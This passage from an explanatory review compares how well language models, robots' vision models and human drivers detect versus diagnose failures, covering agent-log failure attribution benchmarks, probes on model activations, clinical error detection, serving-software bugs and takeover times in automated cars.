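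Opus 5 named the responsible agent in 23 of the long logs but found the right step in only 10 of those. In the other 13, a developer would know which agent to examine but might rewrite an instruction that had worked properly.

### Missing knowledge or failure to report it

A wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks the information it needs. As a language model reads a log, each of its layers represents the text as lists of numbers called activations, and not everything in them affects the answer. Zheng and colleagues tested whether the activations of the seven small models distinguish the failing step from the others. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that gives each step the score

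s(x) = w · x + b

where x is the rescaled list of activations at the end of the step. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that steps labelled as failures score higher than other steps. On a new log, the probe chooses the step with the highest score.

For all seven models, the probe found the right step more often than the best of three prompts, on both short and long logs. It found the step in 37–48% of short logs, compared with 11–24% for the best prompts, and in 18–29% of long logs, compared with 4–18%. (The figures here are from the paper's table, and some differ from those in its text.) When prompted, the largest open model, Qwen 7B, found the step in 9 of the 63 short logs, whereas a probe on its activations found it in 30. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger model, found it in 32.

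Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap". But the comparison was uneven, because the probe learned from labelled failures and the prompted models did not. The probe may partly have learned the annotators' habits. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that decisive steps in Magentic-One's logs tend to come early, and activations can contain information about a step's position. A probe could therefore gain accuracy by favouring early steps. Zheng and colleagues do not report how well a probe would do if it were given only each step's position. They also trained probes at two points in every layer and do not explain how they chose which one to report. Picking the best of dozens of probes on a small test set would inflate the score.

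In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues altered the models' answers directly. Attention heads are parts of a language model that control how much each piece of earlier text influences the current one. The researchers identified one group of heads that had concentrated on the failing step in labelled training logs, and another group that strongly influenced the answer. On a new log, they took the step that most of the first group pointed to and added a signal for that step's number to the second group. This intervention, which they call grafting, also beat the best prompt in all fourteen comparisons. For example, it raised Qwen 7B's score on short logs from 14% to 30%.

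Grafting is better evidence of unreported information than the probe, because the altered model still produces the answer itself. But the same objection about position applies, since a head that always attends to early steps could appear to locate the failure. Even if both results are sound, unreported information explains only part of the problem, because the best probe missed 52% of the failing steps in short logs and 71% in long ones. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on GPT-5.6 or Opus 5, whose developers do not release the activations.

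### Adding structure to the search

The consequences of a mistake often look more suspicious than the mistake itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrong click at step 12 that took a browser to an irrelevant page. The agent spent later steps trying to recover. A method that scores every step separately may choose one of these recovery attempts as the cause of the failure, because a plausible click looks more normal than repeated failures.

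Their method, SOAP, transfers some of the suspicion back to earlier steps. It first gives each step a base score S, using a language model's activations and a collection of other failed runs. It then uses the model's attention to estimate how much each later step depends on each earlier one. The final score of step i is

Sᵢ + γBᵢ

where Bᵢ is the average base score of the later steps, weighted by how much they depend on step i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a wrong click scores 3, a failed retry at the end of the run scores 4, and γ is 0.5. The click's final score is 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. No later steps depend on the retry, so it stays at 4 and SOAP chooses the click.

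SOAP builds its base scores without step labels, so training it takes much less expert work than training a method that requires experts to read every log. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues did use labels on a fifth of the runs to choose settings such as γ, but this is still fewer labels than a probe needs. With a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the labelled step in 47.6% of short Who&When logs and 34.5% of long ones. This supports the idea that small models' activations contain information that their answers leave out.

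DeFA, a method from Deng and colleagues, has a language model draw a graph of which steps used which earlier results. The model then lists suspicious steps, traces each one's sources and effects, and chooses the decisive error. In the film example, the links run from the table retrieved at step 12 to the faulty comparison at step 16 and the answer at step 19. With the model GLM-5.2, the labelled step was among the candidates in 83.2% of Who&When runs, but DeFA chose it in only 52.7%. When the final decision used the same candidates without the links, accuracy fell to 40.2%. As in the multiplier circuit, listing suspects is easier than choosing between them, and knowing how the parts connect helps with that choice.

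*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentScope, a tool that checks a log for ten kinds of failure, such as repeating an action without progress or stopping before the task is finished, and then selects the one that best explains the outcome. The researchers tested it on 303 originally successful runs that they had made fail by inserting errors. AgentScope found the inserted error in 28–31% of cases, whereas a single prompt that listed the kinds of failure found it in 2–4%. But the researchers used the same ten categories to insert the errors and to design the checks, which gave AgentScope an advantage.

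The next table compares each method's result with the best result the same model achieved on the same logs using one of the prompts from Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | Model | Logs | Step accuracy | Best plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentScope | GPT-4o | Inserted errors | 30.0% | 8.9% |
| AgentScope | GPT-5.1 | Inserted errors | 31.4% | 3.3% |
| AgentScope | GPT-5.1 | Who&When, short | 25.4% | 25.4% |
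| AgentScope | GPT-5.1 | Who&When, long | 22.4% | 24.1% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | Who&When, all | 52.7% | 31.5% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro | 80.3% | 69.7% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | Who&When, short | 47.6% | 17.5% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | Who&When, long | 34.5% | 16.1% |

Structure usually helped, but AgentScope's large advantage disappeared when Bi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 on Who&When. The rows aren't directly comparable because the models and logs differ. Who&When Pro, for example, also contains inserted errors and sometimes accepts more than one answer, which may be why even a plain prompt scored about 70%.

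Newer models may need less added structure. If Opus 5's scores in Zheng and colleagues' test held across all 184 Who&When runs, it would find the labelled step in about 46% of them with a simple prompt, not far below DeFA's 53%. None of the papers on AgentScope, DeFA or SOAP tests its method with Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, so it is unclear how much structure would help the strongest models. Long logs also remain a problem. DeFA's accuracy fell to 17.2% on Who&When logs of 33 to 130 steps.

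A method can find the right step and still misidentify what went wrong there. On Who&When Pro, DeFA found the step in 76–80% of runs but named the correct type of failure in only 34–41%. A developer who knows the step can inspect it, but a program that has to repair itself might apply the wrong fix.

Imperfect diagnoses can still be useful. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's reports to revise the written instructions that agents follow when they edit spreadsheets. The agents then solved 6 to 15 percentage points more of 100 new tasks than they did with instructions revised by an existing method. DeFA produced these reports after the runs had ended, so it did not need to be fast. A monitor that has to choose a response immediately would need faster diagnoses than AgentScope's, which took about 25 seconds for a 4-step run and over 12 minutes for a 120-step run.

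### Which step is the right answer?

All these scores depend on the assumption that each failure has one correct answer. Suppose a research agent invents a figure at step 2, a checking agent whose job is to catch such errors approves it at step 4, and a writing agent submits the result at step 6. Researchers use at least three definitions of the step to find, and these can give different answers in a case like this.

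| Target | Benchmark or method | Step in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | Who&When | 2 |
| Point of no return | *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | 4 |
| Error with the greatest effect on the outcome | AgentScope | 2 or 4, depending on the judge |

Chen and colleagues blame step 4 because the system could still have recovered until the checker failed to do its job. Under their stricter formal definition, failure becomes inevitable only when every feasible continuation fails. Taken literally, that definition could put the blame on step 6, because the writing agent might still have noticed the invented figure. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so some chance of recovery nearly always remains, and in practice somebody has to decide how small that chance must be before failure counts as inevitable.

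The Who&When definition is harder to apply when a run contains more than one error that could have caused the failure by itself. Suppose the writing agent also makes an arithmetic mistake at step 5 that would have ruined the answer on its own. Correcting only the invented figure at step 2 or only the arithmetic at step 5 would still leave a wrong answer, so neither step would be decisive under a strict test that changes one step at a time.

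Zhang and colleagues avoid this by also adjusting the actions after the corrected step "to ensure correctness". Correcting step 2 then leads to success, so step 2 counts as decisive. But adjusting the later actions could also make a harmless slip at step 1 decisive, because correcting it would also correct everything that followed. Instead of applying this formula directly, the guidelines told annotators to choose the agent that had made the most serious mistake, and then one of that agent's steps, while allowing "for some subjectivity".

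Bi and colleagues examine a Who&When run in which this choice matters a great deal. The run is labeled as failing at step 4, where WebSurfer retrieved a page of search results but did not extract the information it needed. That was a reasonable stage in a search, and the system could still have recovered. By steps 11 and 15, WebSurfer was repeatedly clicking the same page without making progress, even after another agent gave it more precise instructions. A content filter then triggered an error that ended the run. Somebody improving WebSurfer's searches might choose step 4, while somebody designing a monitor would probably care more about the loop, which the system's own software had detected.

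A model can therefore be marked wrong for giving a reasonable answer to a different question. Bi and colleagues reviewed GPT-5.1's answers on Who&When and found that many of the answers that disagreed with the label named a later step in the same chain of events. Bi and colleagues have a reason to criticise the benchmark's labels, because AgentScope did poorly on it, but their example shows that the criticism has some basis.

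Accepting nearby steps as correct doesn't solve the problem. When Deng and colleagues accepted answers within three steps of the labelled one, GLM-5.2's all-at-once score on Who&When rose from 17.9% to 68.5%, almost level with DeFA's 71.7%. But with that tolerance, an answer of step 5 in a nine-step log would count as correct for any label from step 2 to step 8.

Experts also disagree about the labels. Chen and colleagues measured the agreement between annotators before they discussed their answers, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Krippendorff advises drawing only tentative conclusions from values below 0.8, and none from values below 0.667. Neither Who&When nor Chen and colleagues' benchmark reports how often a single expert's first answer matched the final label, so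 it is hard to say how far a model that scores 50% falls short of a person.

### What the log leaves out

Some failures cannot be traced because the log is incomplete. Who&When records what each agent produced but not everything it received. If an agent gives a wrong total, it may have misread a complete table, or the software may have passed it a table with a row missing. The output could be the same either way. After examining all 184 runs, Chen and colleagues estimated that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures from outputs alone. Someone who guessed in those cases and diagnosed all the others correctly would probably score only a little over 80%.

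The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs from three systems, including one that fixes software. It records the instructions, messages and tool results that each agent received, along with a description of the system. Removing parts of this record shows how much each part contributes to GPT-4o's accuracy with an all-at-once prompt.

| Information in the log | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
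|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62% | 28% |
| No system description | 55% | 21% |
| No inputs | 54% | 18% |
| Outputs only | 51% | 16% |

The full record improved step accuracy by three-quarters but agent accuracy by only about a fifth. The missing inputs mattered more than the missing system description, which makes sense if the main difficulty is telling an agent's own mistake from one it inherited. Incomplete logs therefore account for part of the low score on Who&When.

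Early errors are hard to find even with a complete record. Chen and colleagues' standard method is an agent that can look up individual steps. In Magentic-One runs, it found only 8% of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of the log, compared with 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. An early error, such as dividing a task badly, may show no effects until work much later in the run fails, and by then many other steps could be the cause.

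Chen and colleagues also tested a form of active diagnosis. Their program selected up to three suspect steps, reran the system from each one with a modified instruction, and checked whether the next three steps improved. This raised average step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. They did not continue the reruns to the end of the task because many failures came from the design of the whole system, so correcting one step might not have saved the run. Such a run may have no step that meets the definition of a decisive step, but a benchmark that requires an answer will still have one labeled.

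## Experiments that test detection and diagnosis on the same errors

The experiments on agent logs started from runs that had already failed, so they measured diagnosis without detection. To compare the two, researchers have to give the same model both tasks on the same material and account for how often guessing would give the right answer.

### Allowing for guesswork

Suppose a model reads 1,000 logs of 20 steps each, and half of the logs contain one faulty step. The model says correctly whether a log contains an error 62% of the time. In the faulty logs, it names the right step 30% of the time. Detection looks twice as easy, but a coin toss would score 50% on the yes-or-no question, while a random choice among 20 steps would score 5%. A fairer measure is how far each score has moved from guessing towards perfection:

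score above chance = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

For detection this is 0.12/0.5, or 24%, and for finding the step it is 0.25/0.95, or 26%. The apparent gap came entirely from the difference in chance levels. (A developer who relied on this model would still open the wrong step seven times in ten, so the raw figure matters too.)

The 50% chance level holds only when half of the logs are faulty. If 85% are faulty, a program that always answers "yes" scores 85%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty logs caught and the share of sound logs cleared, so the same program scores 50% however many logs are faulty.

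The wording of the question can also rule out one result in advance. If a model has to name the faulty step or answer "none", every correct location also counts as a correct detection, so on faulty logs the model can never locate more errors than it detects. An experiment can find that diagnosis is easier only if it asks about detection and location separately.

### Reasoning errors with clear locations

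In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that a language model had written for five kinds of puzzle, and marked the first mistake in each. In one solution, the model left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step while sorting four words alphabetically. The word reappeared in the final answer, which was correct, so anyone who checked only the answer would have missed the mistake.

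The table shows GPT-4's results when the researchers asked it about each step in turn. The location scores cover only solutions that contain a mistake. The last column gives the F1 score for GPT-4's judgment of whether the final answer was right. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of reported errors that are real.

| Puzzle | Average steps | Random guess at the step | First mistake located | Verdict on the answer (F1) |
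|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 11.7 | 9% | 39% | 85 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 19% | 63% | 76 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 12% | 67% | 83 |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 20% | 42% | 79 |
| Matching brackets | 24.5 | 4% | 41% | 86 |

These results do not show that detection was easier than location, even though the F1 scores are much higher than the location scores. About 85% of the answers were wrong, so a program that called every answer wrong would score 78. GPT-4 beat that program by at most 8 points and did worse on one puzzle, whereas it located mistakes two to ten times as often as a random guess would. The results also don't firmly show that detection was harder, because Tyen and colleagues inferred GPT-4's verdict on each answer from whether it had found a mistake instead of asking about the answer directly, and GPT-4 was not told that most answers were wrong.

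Ambiguous labels cannot explain these low location scores, although they might explain low scores on agent logs. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between labellers, was at least 0.979 on the four puzzles that people labelled, compared with 0.64 for the steps in the TraceElephant logs.

GPT-4 found more mistakes when asked for more detail, but it also raised more false alarms. On bracket puzzles, when asked one question about the whole solution, it located 7% of mistakes and correctly accepted 98% of sound solutions. When asked about each step, it located 41% of mistakes and accepted 79% of sound solutions. When it also had to write out its reasoning about each step, it located 44% and accepted 14%. Reporting only one of these two rates can make the model look much better or worse than it is.

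Tyen and colleagues also showed that knowing where a mistake is helps a model correct it. They had PaLM 2 rewrite its own solutions from the marked mistake onwards, without giving it an explanation of the mistake. In the object-tracking puzzles, this corrected 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% when the rewriting started at a random step.

### Models that check their own work

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that the format of a model's reasoning affects how well it locates its own errors. They tested eight open models on mathematics, science and commonsense questions. Each model wrote a continuous solution in one condition and, in the other, produced one complete step at a time so that the boundaries between steps were clear.

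The researchers told the models which of their own solutions were wrong and asked them to find the first error. They counted a search as successful if there were no errors before the chosen point, so that the model could restart from there. The models succeeded 60–80% of the time when the solutions were split into separate steps and 30–45% of the time when they were continuous text. Restarting from a point with no earlier errors was two to four times as likely to produce a right answer as restarting after an error.

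This measure is generous, because a model could succeed every time by always choosing the first step. The larger models did not do that, since their choices clustered around the step that three other language models had picked as the first error. But all three agreed in only 51% of cases, so their choice is a rough standard.

The models had more trouble when they had to decide whether an answer was wrong. A single check caught 68.3% of wrong answers and cleared 66.9% of right ones, a balanced accuracy of about 68%, where guessing would give 50%. When the system relied on this check, it spoiled 10.9% of the answers that were originally right and corrected only 6.2% of those that were wrong. Running the check nine times hardly helped. Treating an answer as wrong if any check flagged it caught 94.6% of wrong answers but cleared only 30.9% of right ones, and requiring all nine checks to flag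 it nearly reversed those two rates.

Detection was therefore the weak point of this system. One likely reason is that a model checks its answer with the same knowledge that produced it, so a flaw in that knowledge can both cause an error and hide it.

When the check flagged an answer but the model then found no faulty step, the system made 51.3% of the right answers wrong and corrected 2.0% of the wrong ones. Samanta and colleagues therefore restored the original answer in these cases, and also whenever the system ran out of attempts. With these two rules, the system corrected more answers than it made wrong. A monitor that searches for a cause may thus be able to withdraw some of its false alarms when it finds none.

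### Robots that fail on camera

A vision-language model takes in pictures as well as text, so it can judge from images whether a robot arm has done its job. In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) used the same images to ask such models whether the robot had succeeded and, if it hadn't, why. They created most of the failures in simulation by altering successful movements in seven ways, such as loosening the grip or rotating the gripper by the wrong amount. They also trained their own model, AHA, on failures of this kind.

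Another language model scored each explanation from 0 to 1 by how closely its meaning matched the correct one. These are the results on the largest test set:

| Model | Success or failure judged correctly | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 8.0% | 0.648 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 37.1% | 0.566 |
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 0.784 |
| AHA-13B | 70.2% | 0.768 |

LLaVA hardly ever gave the right verdict, yet its explanations scored almost as well as AHA's. An explanation score of 0.65 must therefore be easy to get, so the table doesn't show that explaining is easier than detecting. LLaVA's 8% accuracy on verdicts is also odd, because a model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on balanced data. Perhaps the set consisted almost entirely of failures and LLaVA kept answering "success", or its answers did not fit the required format. If nearly all the examples were failures, a program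 that always answered "failure" would beat AHA. A fairer test would mix in successes and have the models choose among the seven causes, which gives a chance level of 14%.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) later tested detection more strictly, using 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, with 75% of the failures arising naturally. The best of 13 detectors reached a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is 54% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Models specially trained to detect robot failures mostly did worse than general-purpose models, and also worse than the models they were built from. This is a reason for caution about planted errors, on which much of this training depends. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), for example, generated 36,000 training examples by altering successful movements, though it reports that its detector helped robots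 complete more tasks, both in simulation and in the real world.

Explaining failures has received less attention. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) points out that several robotics benchmarks test what a robot should do and how, but not what went wrong and why, and it introduces a benchmark of real failures to fill that gap. So far, the robot studies show that detection is far from solved, but not how much harder diagnosis is.

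### Pointing to an error without recognising it

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from medicine. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 open language models on pairs of clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The notes in each pair describe the same patient and differ in one sentence. One note might name the wrong bacterium as the cause of an infection, while the other names the right one. The models received each note separately, quoted the evidence they relied on, and classified the note as containing an error or not.

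A model gets a pair right only if it flags the incorrect note and clears the correct one. Guessing at random on each note would get 25% of pairs right, and 13 of the 15 models scored below that.

| Model | Wrong notes flagged | Right notes cleared | Both notes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 63.6% | 51.4% | 20.0% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 73.5% | 25.7% |
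| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 28.0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Gemma 3-4B flagged almost everything. On balanced data, a program that flagged every note would get an F1 score of 0.67, which looks respectable, but it would get no pairs right. On the largest test set, the three models with the highest F1 scores had the three lowest pair scores.

Falling below 25% does not mean that a model's judgement was worse than a coin toss. The notes in a pair are nearly identical, so a model tends to give both the same verdict, and every such pair counts as a failure. The table allows a rough estimate of what happened in the other pairs. Pairs with the same verdict on both notes cancel out when false alarms are subtracted from correct flags, so

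correct pairs − reversed pairs = share of wrong notes flagged + share of right notes cleared − 1

For Qwen 3-32B, the right-hand side is about 21%. The model got 28% of pairs correct, so it must have reversed about 7%. It distinguished between the notes in only about a third of the pairs, and when it did, it was right about four times in five.

Zhang and Beheshti then took the pairs in which a model had flagged both notes and checked whether the evidence it quoted from the incorrect note overlapped with the sentence containing the error.

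| Test set | Error sentence quoted | Random choice of sentence | Score above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedErrBench (English) | 87% | 9% | 86% |
| MedErrBench (Chinese) | 70% | 28% | 59% |
| MEDEC (English) | 69% | 13% | 65% |
| MedRECT (Japanese) | 42% | 10% | 35% |

The best balanced accuracy for detection in any of the 240 test runs was 0.71, 42% above chance. On three of the four sets, the average model located errors better than the best run detected them. This reverses the usual order of difficulty, and the reversal is clearer after adjusting for chance.

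However, a model could quote more than one sentence, which makes a hit easier than the random baseline assumes. On MEDEC, in 38% of the pairs with both notes flagged, the model quoted the critical sentence from the note with the error and its counterpart from the correct note. It seems to have picked the sentence where a mistake would matter most, such as the diagnosis, whether or not that sentence was mistaken. Picking that sentence doesn't diagnose the error, but a doctor would still find it useful to have one sentence to check instead of ten.

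The models failed at judging the sentence once they had found it. They also tended to favour one verdict, which could change with the language. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. Telling the models to answer "no error" when in doubt did not solve the problem, and it made seven of the 15 models switch from flagging too many notes to flagging too few on at least one test set.

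These models had 3 to 70 billion parameters and worked without examples. Zhang and Beheshti also ran OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, but only on MEDEC, where it got 42.3% of pairs right, compared with 24.3% for the best open model. A stronger model may therefore narrow the gap, though a hospital would need much higher accuracy.

### Silent failures and trusted references

Companies run language models on serving software such as vLLM and SGLang, which uses many shortcuts to answer quickly. A bug in a shortcut can make the answers worse without causing a crash or an error message. In one case, a model's accuracy on a standard test fell by nearly 30%. Asked for the cost of a sandwich order, the faulty software produced a fluent calculation that ended at $100 instead of the correct $29. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *EKKA* that developers spent months misdiagnosing the problem before they found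 that the software had applied a setting to every layer of the model instead of only some.

This was a silent failure, but unlike the delivery robot's, it was still hard to diagnose once people had noticed it.

A trusted reference makes both detection and diagnosis easier. The same language model can also run on slower, simpler software that developers believe to be correct. They can then compare the final answers to detect an error, and the intermediate results to find where the two programs start to differ. In the multiplier circuit, this would be like reading X, Y and Z on both the faulty circuit and a working copy.

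Gu and colleagues' system, Ekka, automates the second comparison. A language model first matches corresponding parts of the two programs, which may have different names or divide the work differently. It then writes code that puts their intermediate results into the same format. Since computers round numbers, even two correct programs disagree slightly, so Ekka calculates an error ratio for each part:

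R = ‖T − F‖ / ‖L − F‖

Here T is the result from the suspect software, L is the reference's result at the same low precision, and F is the reference's result at full precision. The bars denote the overall size of a difference. The actual formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. If rounding alone moves the reference by 0.02, R is 1.1 when the suspect software is off by 0.022 and 10 when it is off by 0.2. Ekka searches for the earliest part after which R stays above 1.5, ignoring brief spikes. In the researchers' tests, 99% of sound parts stayed below 1.41, while the faulty parts ranged from 3.13 to over 1,000.

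On 17 real bugs, Ekka included the faulty part among its three suspects in 80% of single attempts, and in 88% of cases with five attempts. Gu and colleagues report that the single-attempt rate was 28% and 34% better than the rates of two general-purpose coding agents without Ekka's comparison tools. Ekka also diagnosed four bugs that were still open, and the developers confirmed all four. Each diagnosis cost about $30.

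These results provide little evidence about detection, because somebody had already reported every bug. Ekka also needs an error that recurs and a correct program to compare with. It is less suitable for faults that depend on the timing of simultaneous requests, and these faults are among the hardest to find by hand.

A reference also helps less when its steps differ from those of the work being checked. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six language models wrong solutions to math problems and asked for the first wrong step. On school-level problems, the best score rose from 55% to 64% when the models could see a correct solution, compared with 18% for guessing. On harder problems, it rose from 43% to 50%, compared with 10% for guessing.

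Comparing two final answers is enough to detect a wrong one, so the reference solution made detection trivial, but the models still failed to locate about a third to a half of the errors. A student may use a different method from the reference solution, or take six steps where it takes three, so Srivatsa and colleagues had the models first rewrite the correct solution in the student's style. This helped most of the models, but one fell from 45% to 19% on the school-level problems. It often copied the student's mistake into its "corrected" version and then made further errors to reach the right answer.

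### When detection is the easier task

Detecting an error requires a reliable expectation, which a robot's motion model or a second program can provide. The clinical models had only their own medical knowledge as a standard, so they could find the relevant sentence and still misjudge it.

The error must also change something that the monitor compares with an expected result. A check of the final answer can't detect a sorting mistake that doesn't affect that answer. A serving bug that lowers accuracy may show up in a benchmark but not in a crash log.

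Diagnosis is harder than detection only if many different causes could have produced the symptom. Designers can sometimes reduce the number of possible causes by splitting one expectation into several. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that build interactive charts for business questions. When the models built charts directly, the results often looked plausible but misstated the question's objective, in up to 77.5% of the relevant cases, and finding the mistake meant reading the code line by line. When the models first wrote down the objective, the constraints and the data to include as separate items, a mismatch in one item identified the part that needed repair. Targeted repairs raised the share of correct specifications from 52% to 80%.

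## Experiments with people: how long it takes to take over

A person who takes over from an automated system often has a deadline, unlike the language models in these experiments. When a car's software returns control to the driver, the alarm has already detected a problem, but the driver still has to find out what is wrong and choose a response before the car reaches the danger.

### The time budget

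A takeover works only if

detecting + warning + looking up + understanding + choosing + acting < time left before harm

where acting includes the time the machine needs to respond. In driving research, "time budget" usually means the part between the warning and the danger.

Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h when its sensors register a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead. Stopping at 8 m/s² takes 58 metres, so the driver has to start braking within the first 142 metres, which the car covers in 4.6 seconds. If the software takes one second to detect the lorry and sound a warning, the driver has 3.6 seconds to look up, understand the scene, decide to brake and press the pedal. A driver who takes 4 seconds will hit the lorry at about 48 km/h.

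Any time the software spends on diagnosis leaves the driver less time to take over. If it waited another second to check whether the object is a lorry or a false reflection, the car would travel another 31 metres, while warning immediately would cause more false alarms.

How quickly a driver can respond hardly matters if the warning comes late enough. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations that their lane-keeping software could not handle. One car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. This left the drivers almost no time to diagnose the problem, so their ability to diagnose it was not the limiting factor.

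### Five seconds or seven

Most takeover experiments concern Level 3 automation. According to *When Context Dominates* (2026), a Level 3 car does all the driving under specific conditions, but the driver must be ready to intervene on request. At Level 2, the driver has to watch the road the whole time.

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator of a car that drove itself at 120 km/h. They told the drivers that the system was flawless and gave them a visual search task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, a tone sounded and an icon lit up. At the same moment, the vehicle in front swerved and revealed a crash blocking the lane. Half the drivers were 5 seconds from the crash and the rest were 7 seconds from it. The next lane was free, but they had to check that for themselves.

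A comparison group drove manually and encountered the same crash without a warning tone. The last column gives the average, across drivers, of the highest acceleration in any direction, so a lower figure means a gentler manoeuvre.

| Group | Drivers analysed | First braking | First steering | Highest acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, 5 seconds | 15 | 2.06 s | 2.27 s | 6.8 m/s² |
| Automated, 7 seconds | 13 | 3.10 s | 3.65 s | 5.7 m/s² |
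| Manual, 5 seconds | 5 | – | – | 2.9 m/s² |
| Manual, 7 seconds | 8 | – | – | 1.8 m/s² |

The drivers who had been steering all along reacted without an alarm, in about half the time that drivers of the automated car took. Even with 7 seconds to respond, drivers of the automated car manoeuvred more violently than manual drivers who had 5 seconds. Already knowing what was happening on the road helped more than an alarm and two extra seconds, though the manual groups were very small.

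With less time, the drivers acted sooner but less carefully. Three drivers given a 5-second warning stopped completely when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either automated group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a vehicle in the blind spot could have caused a second crash. Gold and colleagues interpret braking as a way to gain time while a driver works out what to do. Braking is then a fallback that needs no diagnosis. It has the same weakness as a machine's fallback, because sudden braking endangered any vehicles behind.

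### The average driver and the slow driver

When nothing urgent is happening, takeover times vary much more. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, had 26 drivers either monitor a simulated automated car or read a newspaper until the system prompted them to take control. The prompts came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, according to Claims Journal (2017). Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond, in which time the car, at 70 mph, travelled about 60 to 800 metres. Those who were reading took longer, and their times varied more.

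Designers cannot assume that drivers will respond promptly to a non-urgent request to take over, since the longest time was 25.7 seconds. That driver may not have needed so long, because nobody was in danger and someone who was reading could finish a paragraph first. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' advice that designers should plan for the range of times as well as the average.

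In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Mean takeover times across 520 experimental conditions averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of cause and effect.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
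|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | +0.29 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Any takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Sound instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time available, which suggests that many of them use the spare time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. A short takeover time can therefore indicate an emergency, and Zhang and colleagues advise against treating it as a design target. They also found that drivers did not respond sooner when the request indicated where the hazard was. This partial diagnosis may still help a driver steer the right way, but measuring only takeover time would not reveal that benefit.

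The average takeover time is a poor guide to crash risk, which depends on the slowest drivers. If takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds and follow a lognormal distribution, about 1% of drivers would miss a 7-second deadline, and about one in 1,000 would take more than 10 seconds. The lognormal is a common choice for response times because it has a long tail on the slow side. The real share of slow drivers could be higher because some studies left out drivers who never responded, which made their averages too low.

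Experiments also make takeovers unusually familiar to participants. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant took over nine times, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began. A single earlier takeover makes drivers about a second faster, so these experiments may be a poor guide to how quickly someone would take over after their car had driven without trouble for six months.

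Takeover times are not always longer on real roads. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) calculates an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. But those drivers were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly owners take over when they are allowed to read while the car drives.

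Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers recommend budgets of anywhere from 5 to 15 seconds. They argue for an adaptive budget:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. In the studies where it could be calculated, the recommended buffer averaged 6.0 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A longer time budget helps only up to a point, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. An adaptive budget also requires the system to predict, before the takeover begins, how long this driver will take in this situation. If the sensors detect the obstacle late, the driver will have less time, whatever budget the formula recommends.

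### Hands on the wheel and knowledge of the road

Researchers often record a takeover when the driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), drivers took control by pressing a red button on the steering wheel. A driver can do any of these things without knowing what is happening outside.

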